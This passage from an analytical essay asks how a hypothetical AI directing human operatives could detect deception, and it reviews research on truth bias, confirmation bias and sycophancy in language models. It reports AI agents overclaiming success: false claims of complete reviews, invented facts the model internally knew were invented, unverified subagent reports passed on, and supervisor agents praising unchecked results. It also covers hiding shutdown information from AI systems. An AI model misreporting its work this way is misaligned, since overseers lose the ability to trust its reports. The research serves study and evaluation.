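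## Whether language models notice that a source is lying

A sponsor that kept asking an operative the wrong questions would still be fairly safe if it could recognise a lie when it read one, but people mostly can't. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) summarises decades of experiments in which ordinary people told lies from true statements about as well as by guessing. Police officers and other professionals did little better.

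People also tend to believe statements whether or not they are true, which psychologists call truth bias. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, explains it with truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest because lying is fairly rare and a few prolific liars do much of it. On this account, people grow suspicious only when prompted by something such as a hidden motive, an inconsistency or a third person's warning.

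This is a reasonable policy in everyday life, because if 95% of what people hear is true, someone who believes all of it will be right 95% of the time. It works badly for a handler, because an opponent who controls an agent can keep inconsistencies out of the agent's reports. The theory fits Garbo's handlers better than it fits SOE, because the missing security checks gave SOE's officers a reason to be suspicious and they explained it away.

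People can detect lies with about 70% accuracy, which is better than guessing, when they score a transcript for particular kinds of detail or interview in ways that make lying harder. An AI could apply a scoring method to every message it received.

### Why automated lie detection has stalled

Researchers have been trying to automate the detection of lies from words for 25 years. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combines results from 289 reports, covering 3,653 models tested on 97 datasets. Average accuracy was 74.4% when half of the statements were lies. The best-known manual methods reach 70% or 71%, so the review suggests a ceiling of 70 to 75% for detecting lies from words, whether the method is manual or automated. That is well below the 98% laboratory figure that Mulligan cites for a system that also analyzes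 faces.

If a detector is 74.4% accurate for both lies and truths, it is 2.9 times as likely to flag a lie as a true statement. A sponsor that thought a message had a 20% chance of being a lie would raise its estimate to 42% after a flag. If its first estimate had been 2%, a flag would raise it to only about 6%. In datasets where nine in ten statements were of the same kind, the models averaged 83.6% accuracy, while a program that always gave the more common answer would have scored 90%.

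Loconte, Festor and colleagues attribute the stall more to poor data than to poor software. Only 12% of the reports used tasks in which researchers could check what was true, such as describing a video. In another 26%, researchers inferred which statements were lies from indirect signs, such as court verdicts or other people's impressions. A quarter of the reports used the same collections of reviews, in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fakes from paid crowd workers. A program could score well on those collections by telling the two groups of writers apart, without learning anything about lying.

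More advanced software has helped surprisingly little. Smaller language models such as BERT, which researchers usually train on examples of lies, beat older statistical methods by 3.5 percentage points. Large language models did 1.2 points worse than the older methods, perhaps because researchers mostly prompted them instead of training them on examples. Accuracy fell by up to 4.7 points when researchers tested a model on a different dataset, and some models dropped to chance when researchers switched from one sort of lie to another, such as from false opinions to false intentions.

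The review's searches ended in March 2025, so it can't show whether the models of 2026 have passed the accuracy ceiling. The ceiling may exist because a liar's words don't contain enough information, in which case a cleverer model would do no better. The agreement between unrelated methods supports this explanation. Alternatively, bad labels may be hiding real progress, since even a perfect detector would score only 85% on a dataset in which 15% of the labels were wrong. Only better data can settle the question, but a sponsor would have reason to worry in either case, because the AI's designers could not easily tell whether its verdicts were any good.

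An AI sponsor would also lack the human reviewer that SCSP's proposal for AI case officers includes as a safeguard. This may not matter much for the narrow task of judging whether a statement is a lie. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues showed 373 people the verdicts of a fictitious lie detector and let them overrule it. People followed the detector more when they believed it was 89% accurate than when they believed it was 54% accurate. But the higher its confidence in a verdict, the further they departed from it, especially when the verdict was that someone had lied. Letting people overrule the detector either made the results worse or made no difference. A reviewer who can look at other files or send someone to check would be more useful than one who only rereads the statement.

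### Truth bias in language models

Language models seem to share the human habit of believing what they read, known as truth bias. Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn’t Enough*, collected 4,800 judgements of truthfulness from eight models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, had less truth bias than the others but still more than people. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the average rates of truth bias as 59.3% for the reasoning models and 71.0% for the rest, and cites an earlier study by Markowitz and Hancock that found rates of 67% to 99%. Truth bias is trending downwards, and all of these models are now old.

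A model that believes most of what it is told can still be useful as a judge. Suppose a model accepts 80% of true statements and 60% of lies. It is biased towards belief, but it rejects lies twice as often as true statements (40% against 20%), so a rejection should double the odds that a statement is a lie. A sponsor that knew these rates could correct for the bias. If the model instead accepted 70% of true statements and 70% of lies, no correction would help, because its verdicts would carry no information about whether a statement was true.

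Instructions can move a model towards belief or disbelief without necessarily making it a better judge. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3 judged messages using different psychological theories of lying. When they worked from truth-default theory, they generally called more messages truthful, whether or not the messages were true. When they could look up material on a method that relies on checkable details, they became more inclined to call messages lies in four of five datasets, but less inclined in the fifth, which consisted of interviews about cheating. An AI sponsor instructed to be suspicious might therefore accuse more operatives without a larger share of its accusations being correct.

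### Detail as a sign of honesty

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested one way a model can mistake good writing for honesty. They took 25 real Amazon reviews of household goods and had ChatGPT o1 write 25 fake ones with occasional spelling mistakes. They then asked 288 British adults and seven leading models of early 2025 to tell the real reviews from the fake ones. Because a machine wrote the fake reviews, the experiment is only indirectly about human lies.

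People correctly judged whether a review was real or fake 50.8% of the time, and no model was right more than half the time. People caught 36% of the fakes and the models about 9%. Grok-3 classified every review as real. ChatGPT o1, which had written the fakes, caught about 1% of them. The models' average confidence was also higher, at 86 out of 100 compared with 67 for people.

People distrusted glowing reviews with high ratings, whether real or fake, while the models' accuracy depended heavily on length. The models were more often right about longer real reviews (a correlation of 0.85) and more often wrong about longer fake ones. Meng and colleagues conclude that the models took long, detailed and varied writing as a sign of authenticity. With only 50 reviews, the exact correlations are uncertain, but their opposite directions for real and fake reviews are what one would expect if the models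 simply trusted longer texts.

Detail is some evidence of honesty. Someone who invents a story on the spot often keeps it vague, and people who judge only how detailed a statement is do better at spotting lies than people who try to judge whether it is true. But a careful fabricator has time to prepare details. If 60% of honest reports are detailed but only 30% of careless fabricators' reports are, a detailed report halves the odds of fabrication, and suspicion of 20% should fall to 11%. If a careful fabricator makes 90% of his reports detailed, the same report should raise suspicion from 20% to 27%. A sponsor that had learned its rule from careless liars would therefore adjust its suspicion of a careful one in the wrong direction with every report.

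The rule would also hurt honest operatives. A courier who replies "done" when asked about a delivery gives the sponsor much less detail than one who describes the hallway, the dog and the woman who signed for the parcel. If the sponsor kept the better storytellers and dropped the terse operatives, it might gradually end up with more fabricators. Detail also impressed the Abwehr and the CIA's analysts, so the AI would be repeating a human mistake.

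### Whether models look for evidence against what they believe

Much of the evidence that exposes a lying source is outside his own statements, so it matters whether a model looks for it. Xiao and Yu, whose dead-end histories kept some models following a false lead, used similar invented documents to test for confirmation bias. In one example, the model had to find the author of the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". Three first-hand records from the time named the correct person, and three later documents named someone else, so the model had to judge which documents were more reliable and not just count them. It could search or open a document a total of up to eight times before answering.

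In some trials, the person asking the question added a mild hint. They said they believed the answer was a certain name, which was wrong, but that they weren't sure and would like the model to check. The table shows how much the hint lowered accuracy compared with the plain question, in about 200 sets of documents per model. The last column shows the result when the researchers kept the wrong hint and also told the model to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis.

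| Model | Accuracy lost after wrong hint (points) | Where the model mainly went wrong | Change after instruction to seek opposing evidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | Its searches seldom returned opposing evidence | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | Its searches seldom returned opposing evidence | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | It often left opposing documents unopened | +23.0 |
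| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | It opened opposing documents but still answered wrongly | −10.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | It opened opposing documents but still answered wrongly | +30.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | It opened opposing documents but still answered wrongly | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | None detected | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None detected | None detected | Not reported |
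| Claude Opus 5 | None detected | None detected | Not reported |

The two GPT-5.6 models failed mostly because they never saw the opposing evidence. Luna's searches returned at least one opposing document in 76% of trials without a hint, but in only 20.5% with the wrong hint. Sol's rate fell from 75.5% to 34.5%. Sol seems to have judged the evidence well when it opened it, since it never settled on the suggested name in any of the 66 trials in which it opened an opposing document.

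Part of this may be due to the search tool, since a keyword search for a name returns documents about that name. The wrong hint raised the share of queries containing the suggested name from 14% to 79% for Luna and from 15% to 68% for Sol. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models preferred confirming evidence or tended to repeat the words in the question. Either would harm an AI sponsor in the same way. If it checked on an operative by searching for the employer and address he had given, it would mostly find what he or his controllers had planted for it to find.

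Telling models to look for opposing evidence nearly eliminated the problem in Sol and greatly reduced it in three other models, but MiniMax M2.5 got worse. It opened opposing documents more often, by 7 points, yet its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. A second instruction, to read at least one source for each candidate, also lowered its accuracy, by 12.5 points, and was less effective than the first for the four models that had benefited. The researchers describe these trials as exploratory, but the results show that an instruction can improve a model's search without improving its judgement. A designer would therefore need to know where a particular model goes wrong before choosing an instruction.

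The hint did not affect Opus 5, but the order of search results did. In a related experiment with only three tool calls, Xiao and Yu changed which document appeared first. Putting the misleading document above the correct one made Opus 5 give the wrong answer 26 percentage points more often. It gave the wrong answer in 43% of the 142 trials in which it didn't open the correct document, and in none of the 58 in which it did. Like Sol after the hint, it gave wrong answers mainly when it stopped reading too early.

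Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, found a related habit in a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, that obey a hidden rule, and tries to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three. Suppose the rule is "any three numbers in increasing order" and the player guesses "even numbers that go up by two". Trying 8, 10, 12 will get a yes but teach the player nothing, whereas trying 1, 2, 3 will get a yes that shows the guess was wrong.

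The study gave eleven models, the newest of which was Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to 45 turns at games of this kind. All of them proposed more sets that fitted their current guess than sets that didn't, and the models that favored fitting sets least tended to find the rule most often. Success rates ranged from 6% to 73%. Extended reasoning helped the Qwen3 models win more games but did not make them test their guesses more rigorously. With it, Qwen3-32B's win rate rose from 33% to 41%, but the number of sets it proposed that didn't fit its guess fell from 0.50 to 0.14 for each one that did.

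Two techniques that psychologists developed for people also helped some models. In one, the player proposes something opposite to the last attempt in some respect. In the other, the player looks for two complementary rules instead of one. These techniques raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among the six models that reasoned at length, but the other five gained little or nothing overall. Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models on examples of the better testing. The improvement carried over to a different puzzle and, in a small Qwen3 model, to correcting its own wrong answers to competition mathematics problems. After five retries, that model had solved 60% of one set, compared with 33% before the training. This favours the AI, because a human service would find it hard to retrain all its handlers so cheaply.

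### When the source pushes back

The wrong hint came from the person the model was helping, so the result might reflect sycophancy (agreeing with someone at the expense of accuracy) as well as confirmation bias. When the model made its own guess before searching, the effect was much smaller, and the only detectable change was in GLM-5's accuracy, which improved. This offers only limited reassurance about a sponsor that forms its own opinions, because the people in the documents were invented. The model had no basis for its first guess and little reason to hold on to it, whereas a sponsor's opinion of an operative would rest on months of messages.

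An AI sponsor has nobody above it to please, but it might still defer to its operatives. Developers train chat models to be agreeable to whoever writes to them, and an operative's messages could look much like anyone else's. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* reports that models from three laboratories lost an average of 6.3 points of accuracy when they gave in to pressure, and that reasoning models gave in as much as the others. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), by contrast, found that reasoning generally reduces sycophancy in the final answer, but that models sometimes produced one-sided arguments or faulty calculations to justify agreeing. They were also more sycophantic on subjective questions, and whether an operative is loyal is fairly subjective.

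More recent models still have this problem. In *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning*, GPT-5.2 went along with 36% of mathematics problems that contradicted themselves, or 70% when problems that were too hard for the model are excluded. Training on human approval made the habit stronger. A model may thus notice a contradiction and still carry on as if it weren't there, which is roughly what Kühlenthal did when Garbo told him that someone had sold the network's cover address.

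A sycophantic model might drop its doubts about an operative who responded to them with hurt feelings. Garbo's complaints about money and nerves worked on the Abwehr, and the same complaints could work on a machine that felt no guilt, because its training had rewarded it for smoothing things over. However, none of these experiments involved an operative or a suspected lie, and a designer could presumably train the model to be less agreeable.

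### Judging one source over months

Nearly all of these tests require a verdict on one statement or after a few searches, whereas a handler judges the same person repeatedly. The extra evidence should help. If the 74.4% detector's errors were independent, three flagged messages would raise suspicion from 20% to 86%. But they probably aren't independent, because a detector that flags an honest operative for writing vaguely or in a second language will flag him next month for the same reason. More than four-fifths of the reports in the accuracy review used English only, so a sponsor with operatives in several countries would have particular trouble telling a foreign style from a dishonest one.

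A sponsor could also question an operative, which is an advantage over a detector that reads a fixed statement. Interviews designed to make lying mentally harder reach 71% accuracy, compared with 56% for standard ones. But such methods work partly by giving the liar more to think about than he can manage while speaking. An operative who communicates by text can take an hour to reply, consult his controllers or have a language model draft his answer.

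The harder problem is that a doubled operative may seldom lie. Lie detectors look for statements that the writer knows to be false. Nearly two-thirds of the reports in the review concerned complete fabrications, but in real life people more often put a false detail into a true account. Even a perfect detector would pass the true reports that a controlling service sends to make an operative credible, as well as a false report from an honest operative whom the authorities had fooled.

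Looking for disconfirming evidence should carry over better than reading for lies, but it is easier in the experiments than it would be for a sponsor. In the number game every answer is true, and in Xiao and Yu's documents the correct records are always available. A doubled operative's controllers choose his answers, so a harder question may only give them a chance to send a better lie. The instruction that nearly eliminated GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would help much less if all six documents came from the same opponent.

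## Whether an AI sponsor would need to believe its operatives are succeeding

GPT-5.6 Sol looked for opposing evidence because researchers told it to. An AI sponsor would have to decide for itself to look for evidence against an operative, and it might not do so if it needed to believe he was succeeding. "Need" can mean three things here, with different consequences.

An AI sponsor may want its operatives to be loyal simply because loyal operatives bring its goal closer. In people, that sort of preference is often enough to distort a forecast, as Tappin and colleagues found with American voters.

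An AI sponsor may also have no way to act in the physical world except through its operatives. A human intelligence service that loses an agent still has officers, embassies and other agents, but an AI whose only operative has changed sides may be unable to do anything further. If it plans in writing, nearly every plan it can write will assume that the operative is loyal, because there is little it could plan if he were not.

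Or the AI's training may have rewarded reports of success. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If the person or program grading the model sees only its final report, the model can score as well by confidently claiming to have finished a job as by finishing it. A model trained this way might come to treat "it's done" as the normal end of a task, whether the model or an operative says it.

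### When high stakes favour checking

But a sponsor with a lot at stake, or with only one operative to rely on, has more reason to check whether the work was done. That argument doesn't cover trained habits, which can persist after they stop serving any purpose.

The climber's reasoning is also only partly right about dependence, because a check is useful only if the result could change what the sponsor does. Suppose again that a sponsor sees a 40% chance that an operative has been doubled, and would lose four units by dropping him if he is loyal and one by keeping him if he is doubled. It keeps him, at an expected loss of 0.4 units. A perfect check would eliminate that loss, so it is worth up to 0.4 units. If both losses were ten times larger, the check would be worth up to 4 units, and the climber's reasoning would hold.

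Dependence, however, mainly increases the harm from losing a loyal operative. If that harm rises from four units to 40 while the harm from keeping a doubled operative stays at one, a perfect check is still worth only 0.4 units to a sponsor at 40% suspicion. To drop the operative, that sponsor would now need evidence more than 60 times as likely to come from a doubled operative as from a loyal one. No lie detector for text provides evidence nearly that strong. The average one in Loconte, Festor and colleagues' review would raise the sponsor's suspicion only to 66%. Such a sponsor could reasonably skip most checks, although it might still want to know how far to rely on the operative's reports.

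Dependence can therefore change what a sponsor does without changing what it believes. To separate the two, researchers could give a model the same file on an operative twice, changing only whether he is described as easy to replace or irreplaceable, and ask how likely he is to be a double agent. An impartial model would give the same probability both times, even if it dropped him in one case and kept him in the other. If the probability fell when he was irreplaceable, that would be wishful thinking. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Barkett and colleagues' experiment with the vice-president came close, but it recorded only how the model spent the money.

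### Models that overstate their own success

There is much more evidence on training, starting with how often models overstate what they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a billing service. Every set fit in the model's working context, and a file counted as read if the model read one distinctive line of it. Still, the models missed at least one file completely in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

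The final report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, with a range from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Most of the misleading reports falsely claimed a complete review, and the rest didn't mention the gap. Reviews that falsely claimed to be complete missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, while reviews that covered every file missed 32.4%.

These rates come from five scenarios that the researchers made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. A better guide to ordinary work is *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which examined 435 reports that AI systems gave to software developers in real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one session, a system reported that it had repaired a database. It had changed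 the code, but its repair routine threw away every instruction it was supposed to run, and the developer discovered the failure only by restarting the server.

Yang and colleagues also studied 339 cases in which a system withdrew or corrected a claim after a user challenged it, and 69.3% of those claims overstated success. That figure may be too high for unfaithful claims in general, because users are more likely to notice broken software than a test result credited to the wrong version. Users' complaints may understate how often systems make false reports, because people can only complain about the ones they discover. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected users' accounts of failed delegation, and 10.3% of them involved a system misreporting what it had done.

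*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared systems' claims with the final state of a set of simulated personal apps. Systems that explicitly announce when they have finished claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. The rate varied widely between models, from 13% to 89%.

### Whether a model that reports success believes in it

All these figures concern a model's account of its own work, whereas an AI sponsor would be judging its operatives' accounts of theirs. A model can also tell a grader that a job is finished without believing it.

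There is some evidence that models overstate success without believing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short verbal descriptions. Researchers applied it to transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning, largely from an early version of the model. According to the descriptions, when the model invented facts it internally represented them as inventions, and it often represented its task as having a grader to satisfy. The descriptions may be inaccurate, and the transcripts were not typical. But if the descriptions are roughly right, some overstated success is closer to lying than to wishful thinking. A sponsor with this habit could mislead its developers while still judging its operatives realistically.

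Yang and colleagues cite a case that suggests the opposite. Qwen-AgentWorld includes a model that predicts what a software tool will return. The model learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. Training distorted its forecast of the world as well as its report about it. A sponsor that used such a model to forecast its operatives' progress would be too optimistic from the start.

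Models also pass on claims of success from other systems. According to Anthropic's card, internal reports and preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 5 can relay claims from subagents, the AI systems it gives parts of a job to, without verifying them. The card gives no rate. In a follow-up by Smyth and colleagues, six models had to delegate substantial parts of the review to subagents. The models covered every file more often, but they failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of runs where the review was still incomplete. The Claude models were more misleading in these incomplete reviews than when they worked alone. This is the closest test to a sponsor reading its operatives' reports, although the results can't show whether a main model believed a false report or knew about the gap and hid it.

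A sponsor would be in much the same position as a grader, so the mistakes of AI graders are relevant too. Advani found that AI graders treated longer, more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success, even though a system could produce one just by looking things up, without changing anything. A human operative could give a sponsor the same impression with a long account of a busy day.

The software around a model can make matters worse. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) notes that programs for coordinating AI workers generally confirm that a worker followed the procedure and declared the job finished. Organisations err when they treat this as proof that the work is correct. A sponsor built on such a program might record a delivery as complete because the courier had ticked a box.

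Smyth and colleagues suggest that training on reported success may cause the problem, but they didn't test this, and none of the evidence here establishes it. They cite OpenAI, which blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained the model to admit failure on impossible tasks, but the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. If Smyth and colleagues are right, overstatement should become more common as tasks get harder, because finishing takes more work while claiming to have finished remains easy. But Advani found more false claims of success on easier tasks, where systems announced that they were done after barely looking.

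Developers can apparently reduce the habit. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 was substantially better than its predecessors at disclosing its own lazy work, and that it flagged obvious flaws in data analysis in every test. Opus 5 was also the least misleading of the twelve models in Smyth and colleagues' main experiment, but it still misled in most of its incomplete reviews.

### How memory can turn a claim into a fact

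A sponsor that only acted as if an operative were loyal might come to believe it if it saved that assumption and later mistook it for a finding. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, studied how this happens with sixteen models acting as personal assistants that write notes for their own later use. A user made a doubtful claim in one conversation, which was then erased. In a second conversation, the user asked questions to which the claim was relevant but did not repeat it.

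One user, for example, insisted that people should catalogue and keep everything they own. The assistant noted this as the user's preferred method. When the user later asked for a decluttering guide for a client, the assistant told the client to catalogue every item.

Assistants relied on the claim in later answers in 68.1% of runs where they had saved it and 35.6% where they had not. Assistants may be more likely to save claims they already accept, which would exaggerate the effect of saving, but the difference was still 28.4 percentage points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note made the claim sound more authoritative than the user had, and in 25% it omitted who made the claim. An AI sponsor could similarly turn an operative's statement that he delivered a parcel into a record that the parcel arrived.

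Newer models relied on the claim much less. With one of the study's two assistant programs, reliance fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. The newest models also saved fewer claims, but their reliance was 40.8% when they had saved one and 16.8% when they had not.

Stored beliefs can also affect a model's answers to plain factual questions. In Xiang, Chen and colleagues' *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% of such questions correctly without a memory. With each of seven memory systems that could retrieve misleading things a user had once said, it answered between 56.3% and 63.4% correctly. Asking the model "Are you sure?" generally made its answers worse. Xiang and colleagues think the question reinforced the misleading memory, though the model may also have abandoned some correct answers because it took the question as a hint that they were wrong. Either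 way, an AI sponsor would gain little by asking itself whether it was sure about an operative.

A newer note doesn't reliably override an old one. Qwen3-8B, a small older model, answered correctly 53% of the time when a memory system gave it only a user's current preference, but 26% of the time when the system also retrieved the outdated one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash handled changed preferences much better. A sponsor's file could contain both an early note that an operative was reliable and a later warning about him, and a weak model might rely on the early note.

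Rereading the original messages may be safer than relying on notes. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy in models with memory systems than in models that simply read the earlier conversation, and the step that selects what to remember added substantially to that sycophancy. But reading the full conversation still lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy to 61.7% in Xiang and colleagues' test.

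In Mao and colleagues' trials with MiniMax-M3, an instruction to treat every note as unverified cut reliance on the user's claim from about 37% to 29%. This worked better than having the user take the claim back in conversation. In both studies the claims came from the person the assistant was serving, so a sponsor might give an operative's claims less weight.

### An AI supervisor built on the same model

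If a sponsor can't rely on its own notes, it could ask another copy of itself to supervise. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial of this in a small real business. In the project's second phase, an AI shopkeeper called Claudius sold snacks and merchandise in Anthropic's offices, where staff often tried to trick it. An AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, built on the same model, set Claudius's targets and ruled on its financial decisions.

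Anthropic introduced Cash partly to stop Claudius from giving so much away. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits.

Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two systems had been congratulating each other all night. In one exchange, Cash celebrated going from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline" across four continents. Claudius agreed and listed the 27 notes it had written among the achievements. Neither system seems to have checked these claims against the shop's accounts.

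A fixed procedure helped more than the supervisor, Cash, did. Anthropic made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, but both became more realistic. Cash may have done harm, according to Anthropic, because it shared many of Claudius's blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions in advance, both systems were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

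Claudius could also be credulous when no sale was at stake. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, it accepted without evidence an employee's claim that everyone in their part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Anthropic suspects that many of the systems' problems came from their training to be helpful. If so, a sponsor might trust its operatives too readily even when it had little need for them.

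The trial suggests, but doesn't prove, that a second copy of a model is a poor check on the first. Anthropic describes no comparison with a chief executive built on a different model, and it changed the shopkeeper's model, tools and instructions during the same phase. The eight-to-one ratio doesn't show how many of the approved requests should have been refused. Cash also had sales targets and long conversations with Claudius, unlike a fresh copy that reads only a case file. More forceful instructions eventually stopped the overnight celebrations, so at least some of the trouble came from how Anthropic had set up the role.

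Other evidence against using a second copy is no stronger. The result in which two copies of o4-mini escalated together needs to be replicated. In a case from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), MiniMax-M3 gave an installation job to a worker that a roster falsely listed as part of MiniMax-M3's model family. The worker reported success, MiniMax-M3 asked no one to verify it, and the next session could not find the new feature. One case can't show that the family label caused the trust. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the broader concern that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions.

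But a related model can be a useful check if it has access to other evidence. Before publishing the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a draft of the alignment section and access to many internal discussions. Mythos 5's review noted that the draft omitted how Opus 5 behaved when directing other AI systems, and understated how often it made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic considered the review broadly reasonable and revised the text. Mythos 5 may well share some of Opus 5's assumptions, but it could compare the draft with those internal discussions. To provide a similar check, a second copy of an AI sponsor would need a record of an operative's actions that came from someone other than the operative.

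## What a sponsor without a body can check, and who can shape what it sees

An AI sponsor can easily find records that an operative did not write, such as a shop receipt, a bank's log of a payment, or footage from a camera over a door. But it can't visit the shop, so each record is testimony, like the operative's own message, and the sponsor has to trust the person or machine that made it.

Suppose the operative's job is to deliver a parcel to an office. A photograph of a parcel on a reception desk shows at most that someone once put a similar parcel on a similar desk. A message from the receptionist's account could have been sent by anyone with access to it. A payment record is harder to fake, but it shows only that money moved between two accounts, not what anyone did to earn it. A news report about the office may have been written by a journalist who never went there and was repeating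 a police statement.

A human handler could send a trusted colleague to look at the office. An AI sponsor could pay a second person to visit, but the result would be a second report, and the AI's reasons for believing that person would come from more records.

### Comparing many sources

An AI sponsor could still compare independent sources on a large scale, since it can read far more than any handler. Some of that material would not come from its operatives. Mulligan notes that good satellite imagery is now free online and that anyone can commission commercial pictures with a resolution of about 30 centimetres. Satellite pictures contradicted Curveball's account of his mobile plants.

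Agreement between sources can be strong evidence. Suppose four records bear on whether the parcel arrived. Each would show a delivery nine times in ten if the parcel arrived, and three times in ten if it didn't. If the records are independent and all four show a delivery, the odds that it happened rise by a factor of 3^4, or 81.

However, one authority may control several of the records. Suppose there is a 5% chance that, if the parcel never arrived, somebody has falsified all four records to show that it did. The probability of four confirmations is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3^4, or about 0.058, if the parcel never arrived, and 0.9^4, or about 0.66, if it did. Four confirmations now raise the odds that it arrived by a factor of only about 11.

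Adding more records doesn't solve the problem. Ten confirmations out of ten would raise the odds only about sevenfold, which is less than four out of four would. Ten honest but imperfect records would all agree only about 35% of the time, while a controller can make them agree every time. Perfect agreement is therefore slightly suspicious, so a careful controller would leave some gaps, as MI5 did in its agents' reports. If he imitated the errors of honest records exactly, no number of records could raise the odds more than twentyfold.

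The 5% matters more than anything else in this calculation, and the sponsor would have to guess it. If the authorities don't know the sponsor exists, the true figure is close to zero and comparing sources works well. If they have already turned one of its operatives, 5% may be much too low.

### What limits the authorities

Shaping what an AI reads costs money. Mulligan writes that watching a trained intelligence officer has required several teams, vehicles and a lot of waiting, so only the most capable services could do it regularly. He expects AI to make such surveillance much cheaper. Falsifying a bank's records, a satellite picture and a newspaper would also require several organisations to cooperate and keep quiet. A government might arrange that to deceive one AI system it considered dangerous, but hardly for every automated employer that behaved oddly.

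False records must also agree with each other and with whatever the authorities don't control. Five records form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. If each pair of forged records has an independent 2% chance of containing a contradiction, the chance of at least one contradiction is 18% with five records and 60% with ten. A system that could check every pair would have an advantage over a tired handler. But honest records also contradict each other, because clocks run slow and clerks mistype dates. A sponsor that treated every mismatch as a sign of forgery would repeat the CIA's mistake with Nosenko.

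Legal limits vary by country. In the United States, Executive Order 12333 forbids covert action intended to influence American public opinion or media, which seems to rule out planting a false story in a national newspaper for an AI system to find. Such a rule less clearly prevents an agency from showing a false page to one machine, and it would not stop the police from asking an operative to lie.

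These limits matter most when the authorities need to falsify something, which they often don't. A doubled operative can deliver the parcel while the police watch. The photograph, the receipt and the location record will all be genuine, so the sponsor can't learn whose side he is on by comparing them. MI5 built trust in much the same way, by passing on true information.

Authorities can also keep information off the network. Mulligan expects that people would conceal information about AI systems' "off-switches" from those systems, and that in a loss-of-control emergency they could meet in person or communicate by other non-electronic means. A sponsor that found no sign of an investigation online would therefore have only weak evidence that there was none.

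Authorities might not be able to see which of their stories the other side believed, as MI5 could. They could gain a similar ability by obtaining the sponsor's logs, for example from the company whose computers it ran on. Without the logs, they would have to guess which sources the sponsor trusted, and they might put a lot of effort into falsifying records it never read.

### Cheaper fabrication

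Mulligan argues that generative AI makes fabrication easier to carry out and harder to detect. Few people can invent a persona, keep it up for months and survive vetting, but a language model can supply the storytelling skill. It could write plausible new reports from a fabricator's past ones and the names of his colleagues. Details of the handler's personality and usual questions would make the new reports more persuasive. An AI sponsor would be particularly exposed because its questions arrive in writing.

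Mulligan says agents may already be doing this, but he gives no cases, and his article is mostly about what intelligence services ought to do. The argument is still plausible because it requires only that liars can now produce convincing evidence more easily than before.

Suppose an honest operative can supply a convincing photograph of his work 90% of the time, and a fabricator only 10% of the time. An honest operative is then nine times as likely to supply one, so a sponsor that put the chance of fabrication at 20% should lower it to about 3% after receiving the photograph. If image generators raise the fabricator's success rate to 80%, the same photograph should lower the chance only to 18%. This also hurts honest operatives, because they can no longer clear themselves with a picture.

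Better persuasion has a similar effect on written messages. Mulligan divides what someone says into a part that tracks the truth and a part that is pure persuasion. The listener can't separate the two, so the more persuasive messages become in general, the less any one of them should change the listener's mind. A sponsor that discounted messages this way could avoid many deceptions, but it would learn less from all its operatives, including the loyal ones.

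Fabrication can also make real information hard to find. Mulligan imagines a country that generates ten fake telephone calls for every real call of intelligence value. An eavesdropper who picked one at random would have a 1 in 11 chance of hearing a real call. His remedy is a human agent who knows which calls took place. That works for an intelligence service that trusts its agent, but an AI sponsor would first need to know whether to trust the person who told it.

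### False votes and forged papers

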